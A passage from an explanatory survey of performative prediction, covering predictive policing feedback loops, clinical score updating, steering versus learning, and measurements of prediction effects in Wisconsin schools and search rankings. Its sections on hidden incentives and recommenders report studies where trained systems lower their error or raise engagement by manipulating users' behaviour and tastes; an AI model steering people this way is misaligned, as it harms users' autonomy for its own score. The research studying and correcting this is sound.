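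Ensign and colleagues repeated the exercise with drug crime figures from Oakland, California. Police had recorded 609 incidents in the area with the most records and 7 in an area chosen at random. Estimates of actual drug use, based on public health data, were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36 incidents a day, so the first area should have received 61% of patrols. In a thousand simulated runs of the urn model, each lasting a thousand days, its share converged to 100%. The same happened when the second area was instead the one with the second-most records, where the correct share was 56.7%. Adding crimes that residents had reported, with the same weight as those that officers had discovered, reduced the error but did not remove it.

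They correct for this by discarding a larger share of the records from heavily patrolled areas. When a patrol finds a crime, a second ball is drawn, and a new ball for the crime is added to the urn only if the second ball is the other area's colour. Suppose officers go to the red area on 90 days out of 100 and the black area on the other 10, and find a crime on a fifth of days in either area. The officers will record 18 crimes in the red area and 2 in the black one. Discarding 90% of the red records and 10% of the black ones leaves an average of 1.8 from each, which correctly indicates equal crime rates.

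With this correction, the simulated urns approached the correct shares. Ensign and colleagues also simulated PredPol, a commercial program that police in Los Angeles and other cities were using. In 300 simulations of one year, the program's allocations varied wildly from run to run without the correction and fluctuated around the correct share with it. The correction requires no access to the program's inner workings because it changes only the input data.

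However, the correction depends on officers finding crime at its true rate wherever they patrol. If they search more people per visit in one area, they will find more crime there, and the correction will treat that area as having more crime. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction might not work if this assumption fails, and they cite considerable evidence that crime reporting is skewed by area and type of crime.

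### Clinical scores and the patients they help

Hospitals use risk scores to change what happens to patients. If doctors succeed, the patients rated high-risk do well, and a new model fitted to their outcomes will rate similar patients as safe. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when hospitals repeatedly replace a score with one fitted this way.

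One of their examples is a drug that raises the risk of emergency admission. Suppose that 30% of patients on the drug have an emergency admission, and that stopping it cuts the figure to 10%. The first score gives these patients a risk of 30%, so doctors stop the drug. Analysts then fit a new score using records from before the doctors acted, which still list the drug, and admissions from afterwards. The new score therefore gives patients on the drug a risk of 10%. If it replaces the old one, doctors have no reason to stop the drug, so admissions go back to 30% and the next score gives these patients a risk of 30% again.

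Such swings can also happen when decisions change gradually with the score. Liley and colleagues assumed that treatment increases smoothly with the score and that more treatment lowers risk. Each type of patient then has exactly one score that correctly predicts the risk after the treatment it leads to. If a small rise from that score lowers the resulting risk by at least as much, successive scores end up alternating between two values, unless the first score was the correct one. If treatment changes only slightly with the score, and risk only slightly with treatment, the scores converge.

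A score that has converged may still mislead a doctor. A score of 20% means that 20% of such patients come to harm after receiving the care that doctors usually give in response to that score. It doesn't show how many would come to harm without that care, which the doctor needs to know when deciding whether to give it. Liley and colleagues also show that the converged score need not lead to the best use of a limited treatment budget.

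Better statistical methods don't solve the problem. Liley and colleagues constructed a case in which each new method is better at predicting outcomes for untreated patients, yet its measured performance gets worse once hospitals use the scores. Managers who looked only at measured performance might reject the better score.

Some changes in hospital data call for retraining. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, distinguish changes that come from outside, such as an ageing population, from changes that the model causes, such as fewer readmissions after a warning. The outcomes may look the same in both cases. According to Liley and colleagues, the mistake in routine updating is to treat the effects of intervention as outside change. To tell the two apart, a hospital generally has to observe patients more often, so that it knows what doctors did between the model's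 score and the outcome.

Liley and colleagues also considered keeping the old score and supplementing it with the new one. Doctors would act on the first score, then on a second that estimates the remaining risk, and so on. Each score keeps a clear meaning. In a simplified model, this can bring all patients to nearly the same risk, but the cost of treatment may have no limit, and in some cases the scores behave chaotically.

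### Holdout groups

The most direct remedy is for the hospital to pick a random group of patients in each round and calculate no score for them, so that no score can influence their treatment. Analysts then fit the next model to this group alone. Because the group is chosen at random, it also works like the control arm of a clinical trial, and comparing its outcomes with everyone else's shows whether the score is helping.

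Gathering this information can harm the patients in the holdout group, who are treated without the score. If using the score prevents two admissions per hundred patients, a holdout group of 5,000 will have about a hundred extra admissions. A smaller group would reduce the harm but yield a less precise model. The ethical objection is weakest when a score is new and nobody knows whether it helps. It grows stronger as evidence of benefit accumulates, so the hospitals with the best scores have the most difficulty justifying a holdout group. Liley and colleagues call for careful thought about the ethics but propose no rule for deciding when the harm is acceptable.

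Regulators can affect how often hospitals face this choice. When Liley and colleagues wrote their paper, European Union countries treated an updated score as a new tool that needed its own evaluation. The US Food and Drug Administration had proposed in 2019 to let developers update models under continuous performance monitoring. Liley and colleagues thought this approach could be seriously flawed, because the score itself would affect the outcomes being monitored.

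### Learning from people who have already reacted

An organisation without a holdout group may still be able to use its distorted data. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how much such data reveal about a wider population. In one example, an employment agency tests a model in Bavaria before using it throughout Germany. The model predicts who is likely to stay unemployed for a long time, and job centres offer those people training. If the training works, the Bavarian records no longer show what would have happened without it.

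Rodemann and colleagues derived upper limits on how much worse a model could do in the population than in the sample. The limits rise with the share of people in the sample whose data changed after the predictions, which the authors call a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. In the worst case, people in the sample behave as predicted while people elsewhere do the opposite, so the model looks accurate in Bavaria but fails in the rest of the country.

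Rodemann and colleagues find that the model fitted first, before anyone had reacted, has the strongest guarantee, and that each retraining on the changed sample weakens it. The changed samples still help to estimate how many people will react when the agency uses the model more widely. Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 people, 50 react in the first round, 30 in the second and 20 in the third. An estimate based on the round with the most reactions puts the population's response rate below 6.1% with 95% confidence. Pooling the three rounds lowers that limit to 3.9%. They therefore recommend keeping the original model and using the later data only to estimate the size of the reaction.

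They illustrated the limits with German labour-market records from 1975 to 2017. Among 60,147 people who had lost a job in 2012, 1,816 had at least one recorded characteristic that was different 14 days later. This limited the extra error to about 0.3 on the model's logarithmic scale, with 0.29 of this coming from the 3% of people whose data had changed. The guarantee is weak, since forecasting 50% for everybody gives a total error of about 0.69 on the same scale.

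For 41,585 people who had lost their jobs in the same year, they simulated training between 1% and 50% of those at highest risk, and assumed that everyone who received training found work. The limit rose as the share in training increased. Neither exercise measured how a real model's accuracy changed, because the records did not include past predictions. A higher limit allows a larger error, but the actual error may stay small.

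A high response rate may also mean that the agency's training is working, so the agency has little reason to help fewer people for the sake of a better guarantee. It also cannot rely on the original model forever. The analysis leaves out changes unrelated to predictions, such as a recession or an ageing workforce, which can make that model out of date. The agency would then need recent records of people unaffected by any prediction, and to get them it may have to withhold the model's help from some job seekers.

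## Why can the model with the lowest error be one that steers?

A model can have a low error because it predicts people well, or because its use makes people easier to predict. Retraining is meant to achieve only the first. A forecaster who wants the lowest possible error has to consider the second too, and may have a reason to change people's behaviour just to lower the error.

### Learning and steering

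Performative risk is a model's average error on the data that its own use produces. If Risk(θ, D) is the average error of model θ on data D, and D(θ) is again the data that θ produces, the performative risk is

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A model is performatively optimal if no other available model has lower performative risk. The symbol θ appears twice in the formula because a new model changes both the predictions and the outcomes they have to match.

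Suppose an organisation now uses model φ and is thinking of replacing it with θ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of the new model into two parts:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The term before the brackets is θ's error on data the organisation already holds. Reducing it is learning in the ordinary machine-learning sense. The term in brackets is the change in θ's error once people have reacted to θ. An organisation steers when it chooses a model that makes this term negative.

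A firm whose predictions don't influence anyone can lower its error only by learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to a company too small to influence the market price. They measure a firm's performative power by how far, on average, it could move people's data by changing its algorithm. Under some technical conditions, a firm's gain from steering is at most a constant multiple of this power.

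### A better score from a less accurate forecast

In the school with weak positive feedback (e = 0.2), steering lowers error. The stable model, t = 0.125, correctly forecasts a 62.5% pass rate for last year's successful pupils, but a different model has a lower squared error.

If an event has probability p and the forecast is f, the expected squared error is

p(1 − p) + (p − f)².

The second part is the penalty for missing the true probability. The first part remains even if the forecast is exactly right, because nobody knows which pupils will pass. It is largest when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%.

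For pupils who passed last year, the forecast is 0.5 + t and the true chance is 0.6 + 0.2t. Putting these into the formula gives

PR(t) = (0.6 + 0.2t)(0.4 − 0.2t) + (0.1 − 0.8t)² = 0.25 − 0.2t + 0.6t².

The other pupils are a mirror image and have the same error. The curve is lowest at t = 0.1667, where its slope, −0.2 + 1.2t, is zero. The school then forecasts 66.7%, and 63.3% pass. The forecast is 3.3 percentage points too high, which adds 0.0011 to the error. But the pass rate has moved further from 50%, which cuts the unavoidable part of the error from 0.2344 to 0.2322. The total error is 0.2333, compared with 0.2344 for the stable model.

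The school couldn't discover this from its existing records. On the data that the stable model produced, the optimal model has an error of 0.2361, so it looks like the worse of the two. Its advantage comes entirely from the steering term, which is −0.0028. If the school releases it anyway and then retrains, the best fit to the new data is t = 0.1333. Further retraining leads back to 0.125, so the school has to stop retraining to keep the optimal model.

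The gain here is less than half a percent of the error. With other strengths of feedback, the formula becomes PR(t) = 0.25 − 0.2t + (1 − 2e)t², and the gain can be much larger. The table gives forecasts and results for the pupils who passed last year.

| Feedback | Stable model: forecast and pass rate | Error | Optimal model: forecast | Pass rate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.2 | 62.5% | 0.2344 | 66.7% | 63.3% | 0.2333 |
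| e = 0.7 | 83.3% | 0.1389 | 100% | 95% | 0.0500 |
| e = −1.2 | 54.5% | 0.2479 | 52.9% | 56.5% | 0.2471 |

With e = 0.7, the error keeps falling as t rises, until the forecasts reach 100% and 0%. At that point, 5% of the pupils who failed last year pass, compared with 16.7% under the stable model. With e = −1.2, the optimal model makes the two groups' forecasts more alike. The weaker group therefore gets less of the extra teaching that low forecasts bring, and its pass rate falls from 45.5% to 43.5%. In all three schools, the model with the lowest error makes last year's weaker pupils fail more often, because that makes their results easier to predict.

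When feedback is weak, the stable and optimal models may be close enough that the difference doesn't matter. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved a limit on the distance between them that shrinks with the sensitivity of the data. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic showed in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that this limit can be too loose to be useful, and that the stable model can even be the worst available. In a version of their example, a model has one parameter θ, releasing it produces the outcome z = 0.75θ, and its loss is θ²/2 − θz, which can be negative. The best fit to any outcome is θ = z, so each retraining reduces θ to three quarters of its previous value, and it approaches zero. Substituting z = 0.75θ into the loss gives a performative risk of −0.25θ², which is highest at zero, so each retraining fits the latest data as well as possible but increases the performative risk.

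### What it costs to find the optimal model

An organisation can check whether a model is stable by refitting it to the data it produces. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that, to be sure a model is optimal, the organisation would also have to know how every other model would perform on the data its own release would produce. The organisation can learn about those data by releasing models to real people, or it can make assumptions about how people react.

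The simplest method is to make a small change to the model, release it, see whether the error falls, and continue in whichever direction lowers it. This needs a lot of people. Suppose the school with e = 0.2 tried only its stable and optimal models and compared their errors. It would need about 150,000 pupils under each model for the true difference to be as large as two standard errors, a common threshold.

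A search that makes small changes can also stop in a shallow valley if the graph of performative risk has several. Miller and colleagues showed that the risk is convex, meaning that its graph is bowl-shaped and any local minimum is the lowest point overall, if two conditions hold. The first uses the sensitivity ε, the curvature γ and the smoothness β from the retraining theorem, and requires ε to be at most γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining. The second is, roughly, that any fixed model's error on the data produced by a model halfway between two others is no higher than its error on an equal mix of those two models' data.

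For the schools, γ/(2β) is 0.5. At e = 0.7, retraining would still converge, but the risk curve bends downwards and the optimal model is at the edge of the allowed range. The condition is stricter than necessary, since the school with e = −1.2 violates it and still has a bowl-shaped curve. Miller and colleagues also found cases in which the risk is convex however strong the feedback is. One is forecasting an election margin when the actual margin changes linearly with the model's parameters.

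#### Estimating the reaction first

If the reaction has a simple form, the organisation can estimate it and then calculate the optimal model. Miller and colleagues do this for data that shift linearly with the model's parameters. They release many randomly chosen models, measure how far the data move, and collect more data under a model with all its parameters set to zero. They can then simulate the data that any other model would produce. For a model with ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.01 in the error, this takes on the order of a thousand cases, compared with a million for the method of small changes, ignoring constant factors. In their credit-scoring simulation with weak feedback, a few thousand cases were enough for their method, while the method of small changes had not fully converged after a million.

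The school needs fewer pupils to detect its feedback if it tries models that nobody would otherwise choose. About 180 pupils under each of two very different models could be enough. The first model forecasts a 50% chance of passing for everyone. The second forecasts a certain pass for everyone who passed last year and a certain fail for everyone else. Among pupils who passed last year, the pass rate would be 60% under the first model and 70% under the second, a difference that is easy to see. But if half of the 180 pupils under the second model had failed last year, about seven fewer of those 90 would pass than under the stable model.

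The calculation also goes wrong if it assumes the wrong form for the reaction. For example, teachers might ignore moderate forecasts and react only to extreme ones. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe work by Lin and Zrnic showing that more data cannot remove this error, although a somewhat wrong model of the reaction can still do better than a search without a model when data are scarce.

#### Ruling models out without releasing them

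In *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022) adapted methods for bandit problems, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines while paying for each try. They measure a search by its regret, the total by which the released models' errors exceed the error of the optimal model. This measure accounts for the people subject to bad models during the search.

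A forecaster learns more from each try than the gambler does. After releasing one model, it can calculate how any other model would have performed on the resulting data. Apart from sampling error, it is then unsure only of how much the data would change under that other model, and the sensitivity limits this change. Suppose the school with t = 0.125 knows that e is at most 0.2 in size and is considering a model that forecasts 20% for last year's successful pupils and 80% for the others. On the existing data, that model's error would be 0.415. The strongest possible reaction could lower this only by 0.051, to 0.364. The school already has an error of 0.234, so it can reject the other model without trying it on anyone.

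Models that pass such checks still have to be tried, and there can be a great many of them. In the worst case, the excess error of the final model shrinks only as T to the power −1/(d + 2), where T is the number of releases and d is at most the number of parameters. Ignoring constants and the strength of the feedback, reducing the excess to 0.1 takes a thousand releases if d is 1 and a million if d is 4. At one release a week, a thousand releases take 19 years. The search is much easier when feedback is weak. When there is no feedback, a single release is enough if it yields plenty of data.

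Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, argue that the bottleneck is often the number of model releases rather than the amount of data. A large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release only a few dozen new models a year. Their method finds a stable random mixture of models after roughly d log(1/ε) releases, where d is the number of parameters and ε is now the permitted error. For ten parameters and an error of 0.01, that is about 46 releases, ignoring constants and smaller factors. The method needs no assumption about how people react. But it only guarantees that the mixture is stable, and a model that changed the data could still have a much lower error.

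### Steering that nobody asked for

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies how developers can accidentally end up with a model that steers, even if they never search for an optimal one. In the paper's terms, a system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour would improve its score. The incentive is hidden if the training method would not lead the system to learn the behaviour, however long training lasted. For example, a recommender graded on how well it predicts clicks could score higher by driving away users who are hard to predict. Ordinary training may hide this incentive, because each update depends only on the current error and not on who will be using the service next month.

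Changing the training method can make the incentive take effect even if the scoring method stays the same. Krueger and colleagues tested this with population-based training, which trains many copies of a system side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and varies their settings. A copy whose predictions happen to make later cases easier scores better on them, so it is more likely to survive.

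In one test, a system had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, and the intended answer was zero for both. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became perfectly predictable in the next round. Ordinary training almost always gave the intended answer. Population-based training often produced systems that made a larger error now, which led to a smaller one later, especially with large populations and short intervals.

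In another test, an agent played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. Training rewarded only the current round, so the agent should have learned never to cooperate. Population-based training again often produced cooperation. So did Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, in three out of five runs without any outer selection. The agent usually repeated its last move, so it tended to cooperate in rounds where earlier cooperation had already raised its score, and Q-learning attributed the higher score to the current move. Setting a system's time horizon to a single step therefore does not guarantee that it will learn short-sighted behaviour.

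Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. The researchers ran 20 trials with ordinary training and 20 with population-based training, using 20 copies of the system. Population-based training raised accuracy and changed the mix of users faster, and it changed users' interests faster and further. Within a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user was left. Some change was inevitable in the simulation, so the evidence for an incentive is the additional change under population-based training. This additional change appeared only in systems that were more than 60% accurate.

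Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each copy of the system to a different group of users at every step. If a copy makes its users more predictable, another copy gets the benefit, so the first gains no advantage in the selection. Context swapping brought behaviour in the two simple tests close to that under ordinary training, with some exceptions for small populations. It didn't work in the news simulation, and Krueger and colleagues concluded that other remedies were needed.

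#### Recommenders that change what people like

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studies recommenders that use reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward) to maximise engagement over a long period. Such a system can increase engagement by finding what users like, or by changing users' tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy.

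The study used simulated users whose tastes lay on a one-dimensional scale. In some regions of the scale, users chose less randomly, so a recommender could gain by shifting users' tastes there. Carroll and colleagues compared a long-term system with a short-sighted one that maximised immediate engagement. They also asked how engaging the recommended items would have been to users who had kept their original tastes, and to users whose tastes had developed under random recommendations, which they treated as a rough stand-in for natural change.

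| Average total score | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement with current tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Engagement if judged by original tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Engagement if judged by "natural" tastes | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term system had the highest engagement, but users would have got almost nothing from its recommendations if their tastes had not changed. The short-sighted system shifted tastes in the same direction, but less.

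The penalised system in the last column was trained to maximise the sum of all three scores. Its good results in the last two rows are partly built in, since the researchers judged it by the scores they had trained it on. Its engagement is more informative, at about 30% below the long-term system's and lower than even the short-sighted system's. A company that earns money from engagement would have to accept less engagement to use the penalty.

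A real platform can't observe its users' tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model of the simulated users on their past choices, and used it to predict how tastes would change under a new recommender before its release. A penalised system trained entirely on this model still reached a true total of 15.52 across the three scores, against 3.36 without the penalty. The model ranked the systems correctly but overestimated the totals of the unpenalised ones, predicting 8.91 for one whose true total was 6.33.

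The penalty is crude protection because people also change their tastes for good reasons. Carroll and colleagues accept that it will sometimes punish harmless recommenders, and they say nobody should want a system that tries to keep tastes fixed. Krueger and colleagues would often rather remove the reward for changing people than reward keeping them the same, so that a good argument can still change a reader's mind. But their method failed in the news simulation, and the short-sighted recommender shifted tastes without being rewarded for it.

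Both studies created settings that rewarded steering, so they show that it can arise but not how common it is. An experiment on a live service gives some idea of how much a platform could steer if it had a reason to. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Mendler-Dünner and co-authors used a browser extension in 2024 to rearrange search results at random for real users. Consistently moving the top result down distorted its traffic by as much as 66%. The experiment measured the search engine's ability to steer, but not whether its training rewards steering.

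### Steering towards a stated goal

So far the forecaster has aimed for low error, and any effect on people has been a means to that or a by-product. A school might instead use predictions to get more pupils to graduate. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) treats the two aims as different choices of loss, the quantity that the forecaster tries to minimise. Let y be 1 if the pupil graduates and 0 otherwise, and let ŷ be the forecast. Squared error, (ŷ − y)², rewards accuracy, not graduation. The loss 1 − y rewards graduation and does not include ŷ, so the forecast matters only for what it leads people to do.

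Suppose a school can publish one of three forecasts for a pupil:

- After a forecast of 10%, teachers give up on the pupil, who then has a 10% chance of graduating.
- After a forecast of 40%, the pupil gets a tutor and has an 80% chance.
- After a forecast of 90%, the school does nothing special and the pupil has a 70% chance.

The expected squared errors for forecasts of 10%, 40% and 90% are 0.09, 0.32 and 0.25, so a school that wants accuracy publishes 10%. A school that minimises 1 − y publishes 40%, which is badly wrong but gets the pupil a tutor. If a school adds the two losses together, the best forecast is 90% when 1 − y has half the weight of squared error, and 40% when the weights are equal. Someone has to choose that weight, because it can't be derived from accuracy. The calculation also doesn't settle the ethical question of whether a school may publish a false forecast for a pupil's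 benefit.

An institution can't pursue a goal of this kind by retraining its model. Miller and colleagues consider a bank that wants accurate predictions but also few defaults, so it adds a penalty for defaults to its loss. When the bank retrains, it treats the defaults in its latest data as fixed, so every candidate model gets the same penalty and the bank chooses the same model it would have chosen without one. To reduce defaults, it has to work out how each model would change them. Under the conditions that Miller and colleagues give for data that shift linearly with the model, adding a convex penalty on outcomes keeps the performative risk convex, so the penalty doesn't make the search harder in that respect.

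Changing the goal normally means searching again from the beginning. Kim and Perdomo avoid this with a performative omnipredictor, a single model that estimates each person's chance of a good outcome under each possible forecast or decision. Users can then choose the best decision for any goal in a set agreed beforehand, even if the goals conflict. For each of those goals, the model only has to lead to decisions nearly as good as those of the best rule in a chosen class. It doesn't have to reproduce how the world works, which may be too complicated to learn.

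Kim and Perdomo proved that such models exist and gave a way to train them that works even when reactions to the predictions are strong or sudden. The method assumes that a prediction affects only the outcome, so it doesn't cover loan applicants who change their payment patterns to look safer. It also requires data from people who received their forecasts or decisions at random. For the school, that means giving some pupils the 10% forecast to find out how much harm it does.

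## How can the effect of a prediction be measured?

The basic method is to compare what happens to similar people who received different predictions. Ordinary records rarely allow this, because each person gets only one prediction and similar people usually get similar ones. Researchers therefore look for differences in predictions that have nothing to do with the people themselves, such as those produced by a lottery or an arbitrary cut-off.

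Forecasters need to measure a prediction's effect to build the reaction into a forecast or to steer towards a lower error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner conjecture that every significant social prediction problem is performative to some extent. If so, forecasters mainly need to know how large the effect is.

### Why ordinary records are not enough

Suppose the school with weak positive feedback has settled on its stable model. It forecasts a 62.5% chance of passing for everyone who passed last year, and 62.5% of them pass. An analyst who doesn't know the strength of the feedback, e, could explain this result in several ways:

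| Assumed feedback | Pass rate after a forecast of 50% | After 62.5% | After 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| e = 0.2 (the truth) | 60% | 62.5% | 70% |
| e = 1 | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |
| e = −1.2 | 77.5% | 62.5% | 17.5% |

All four explanations fit the records, but they imply different outcomes under any other forecast. Data on more pupils wouldn't show which one is correct, because every pupil with the same history received the same forecast.

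Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, proved that this problem is general. If people's features completely determine their predictions, records cannot separate the effect of the predictions from the effect of the features without further assumptions. The quantity to estimate is

M(x, ŷ) = E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

which is the average outcome Y for people with features x if someone set their prediction to ŷ. The "do" marks the difference between setting a prediction and merely observing people who happened to receive it.

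Their method, predicting from predictions, trains a second model on each person's features, prediction and outcome. If the second model has learned M, an organisation can feed it the predictions of an unreleased model to see which outcomes to expect. But adding predictions as an input can make the second model less accurate. In one simulation, the old predictions were fully determined by the features, and the second model attributed all the differences in outcomes to the predictions. When the predictions came from a new model, it made larger errors than a model that did not use predictions.

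### Where usable differences come from

The most dependable method is to vary the forecasts at random. Suppose the school randomly raises or lowers each forecast by five percentage points. Pupils with the same history then get different forecasts, and any systematic difference in their results must come from the forecasts. With e = 0.2, the ten-point gap between forecasts changes the pass rate by two points. The school would need about 4,700 pupils in each group for that difference to equal two standard errors. A hospital's holdout group is a similar experiment.

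Such an experiment shows only how people react to predictions they had some chance of receiving, a condition Mendler-Dünner and colleagues call output overlap. For example, an experiment with forecasts between 57.5% and 67.5% doesn't show how pupils would respond to a forecast of 20%.

Some predictions and decisions are already partly random. An organisation may add noise to its predictions to protect privacy, or make some of its decisions by lottery. An admissions test also measures ability imperfectly, so two equally able applicants can get different scores and therefore different predictions. An analyst who knows something about how noisy the test is can use that difference to estimate the prediction's effect. Deliberate randomisation is often harder to arrange. For example, a lender would have to assign interest rates at random to see how they affect repayment, and Mendler-Dünner and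 colleagues note that regulation is an obstacle.

Cut-offs are a second source of evidence. Many systems turn a score into a category, such as "high risk", and people just above the cut-off differ little from people just below it. If outcomes jump at the cut-off, the category probably caused the jump. This design, known as regression discontinuity, assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the cut-off and that nobody can adjust scores to land on the preferred side. It measures the effect only for people near the cut-off. To apply the result to everyone else, the analyst has to assume that the category has the same effect regardless of a person's features.

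The third source is a mismatch in complexity. Suppose loan repayment would rise in a straight line with income if the bank made no predictions, but the bank's scores include a term 2x², where x is income. If repayment then contains a term 0.4x², that term must come from the scores' effect, so each unit of score changes repayment by 0.2. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues expect such mismatches to be common, because modern models are often more complex than the relationships they describe. But if repayment curves with income for some other reason, the method wrongly attributes that curve to the scores, and the bank can't detect the mistake from the same records.

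Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested all three conditions using census data on income and simulated reactions. In each case, the second model predicted outcomes under a new model about as well as a model trained on data collected under that new model. The simulations met the method's assumptions by design, including that predictions change outcomes but not features. Errors grew as the new model's predictions moved further from the old ones, so the researchers recommend small, gradual updates. The method also requires organisations to keep a record of their predictions, which few public data sets include.

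### A warning system in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's public schools provide one of the largest real-world tests of a prediction's effect. In 2012, the state's education department launched the Dropout Early Warning System to estimate each middle-school pupil's chance of graduating from high school on time. The system used more than 40 features, including test scores, attendance and family income. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) studied its predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders whose later results the state had recorded.

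The system ranked pupils well. Nearly 97% of those it rated low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those at moderate risk and fewer than 70% of those at high risk. But these figures don't show whether the warnings helped, because they don't show how many high-risk pupils would have graduated without a warning.

To find out, Perdomo and colleagues used the system's cut-off. For nearly every pupil, the system calculated a range from about 0.03 below the estimated chance of graduating to about 0.03 above it. Pupils were high-risk if their whole range was below 0.785, low-risk if it was all above 0.785, and moderate-risk otherwise. A pupil whose range ended at 0.784 was therefore high-risk, while one whose range ended at 0.786 was not. The department advised schools to attend to the high-risk group first.

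The main comparison covered 1,888 pupils within 0.01 of the line between moderate and high risk, in districts that logged on to the system at least once a year. Being labelled high instead of moderate risk raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2 to 11.6). Being labelled moderate instead of low risk raised it by an estimated 2.2 points (−2.7 to 7.1). Both intervals include zero, so the labels may have had a useful effect or no effect.

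Nothing suggested that schools had manipulated the scores, and pupils on either side of the line had similar attendance and backgrounds. But there were too few pupils near the line for the interval around 4.8 points to exclude zero. About twice as many would have been enough. When Perdomo and colleagues doubled the width of the window, the number of pupils nearly doubled, but the estimate fell to 2.4 points and the interval still included zero.

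Perdomo and colleagues also tried predicting from predictions. The state trained a new model every year, so similar pupils in different years could get different scores, and the researchers treated this variation as roughly random. Adding the system's scores and labels to pupils' other features did not improve predictions of who would graduate. This could mean the warnings had no effect, or that the scores varied too little from year to year to reveal one.

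The study measured the effect of a label, not of any particular kind of help, so even a precise estimate wouldn't have shown which kinds of help work. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the department never prescribed what schools should do about a score, and nobody systematically recorded what they did. If the label had no effect, the schools may have ignored it, or they may have offered help that didn't work. The study also compared high-risk pupils with moderate-risk pupils, who may have received some attention too, so it didn't measure the effect of having the system versus not having it.

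A trial that assigns whole schools at random can come closer to that. Perdomo and colleagues describe one from 2014 that covered 73 Midwestern schools with roughly 38,000 pupils. About half of the schools adopted an early warning system. After a year, chronic absence had fallen slightly in those schools, but the researchers found no effect on other measures, such as suspensions and low grades. One year was too short to observe most graduations.

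#### Did the schools need individual scores?

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools could have found the same pupils without predicting anything about individuals. They trained one model on all the available features and another only on information about schools and districts, such as average test scores and local income. In a test group of about 40,000 pupils, they compared the 11% that each model rated most likely to drop out. Of these pupils, 61% graduated on time in the full model's group, compared with 68% in the school-level model's group.

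They argue that this gap makes no practical difference. If some form of help adds five points to a pupil's chance of graduating, it can have that full effect on anyone whose chance is well below 95%, and both groups are far below that. They assume that help works equally well for all such pupils. Their argument also means accepting that the school-level model misses struggling pupils in good schools. These pupils made up about 10% of the test group. The full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating, but the school-level model did not rate them high-risk.

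In Wisconsin, five of more than 500 schools accounted for 10% of all dropouts, so knowing a pupil's school was already very informative about their risk of dropping out. Perdomo and colleagues caution against applying the result to places with a different social geography, such as New York City. Where it holds, the state could spend less effort on predicting and more on finding help that works.

### Measuring a firm's power over its users

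The Wisconsin study estimated the effect of one label. To assess a large platform, one might instead want to know how far it could move people if it tried. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define this as

P = sup over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where the sum runs over every person u in a population U. F is the set of actions open to the firm, such as the ranking algorithms it could release. z(u) is the person's data under the current algorithm, and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm chose f instead. The function dist measures how far apart the two are. The firm's performative power is the average distance under the action that moves people most (strictly, "sup" is the smallest number that no action exceeds).

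Suppose a video platform could make half its viewers watch ten minutes more each day and the other half ten minutes less. Average viewing would stay the same, but the platform's power would be at least ten minutes, because the definition counts movement in either direction. A trial that compares only averages can therefore understate a firm's power but cannot overstate it, apart from sampling error. Testing any single action also gives only a lower limit, since another action might move people further. Both limits make it much easier to show that a firm has power than to show that it has none.

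The investigator chooses the population, the actions and the data. On a video platform, Hardt and colleagues could measure how viewers change what they watch, or how creators change their videos to suit the algorithm. The platform might have a lot of power over one group and little over the other. The calculation doesn't require defining the platform's market or knowing what the platform is trying to maximise, two common obstacles in competition cases.

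#### An experiment on search results

A search engine ranks pages by how useful it predicts they will be, and the ranking influences which pages people visit. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured this influence without the search companies' cooperation. They recruited 85 people to install a browser extension called Powermeter. Whenever a participant searched on Google or Bing, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, too short a delay for people to notice, while it arranged the results in a randomly chosen way. Some arrangements swapped two of the top three results, and others hid advertisements or shopping boxes.

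Between September 2023 and January 2024, the extension recorded 56,971 clicks, of which 45,625 remained after cleaning. On Google, the top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when it moved down one place, a loss of about 44%. When it moved down two places, it lost more than half its clicks. The second result lost 39% of its clicks when it moved down one place. Results on Bing also lost clicks when they moved down, but the Bing data cover only about 600 searches.

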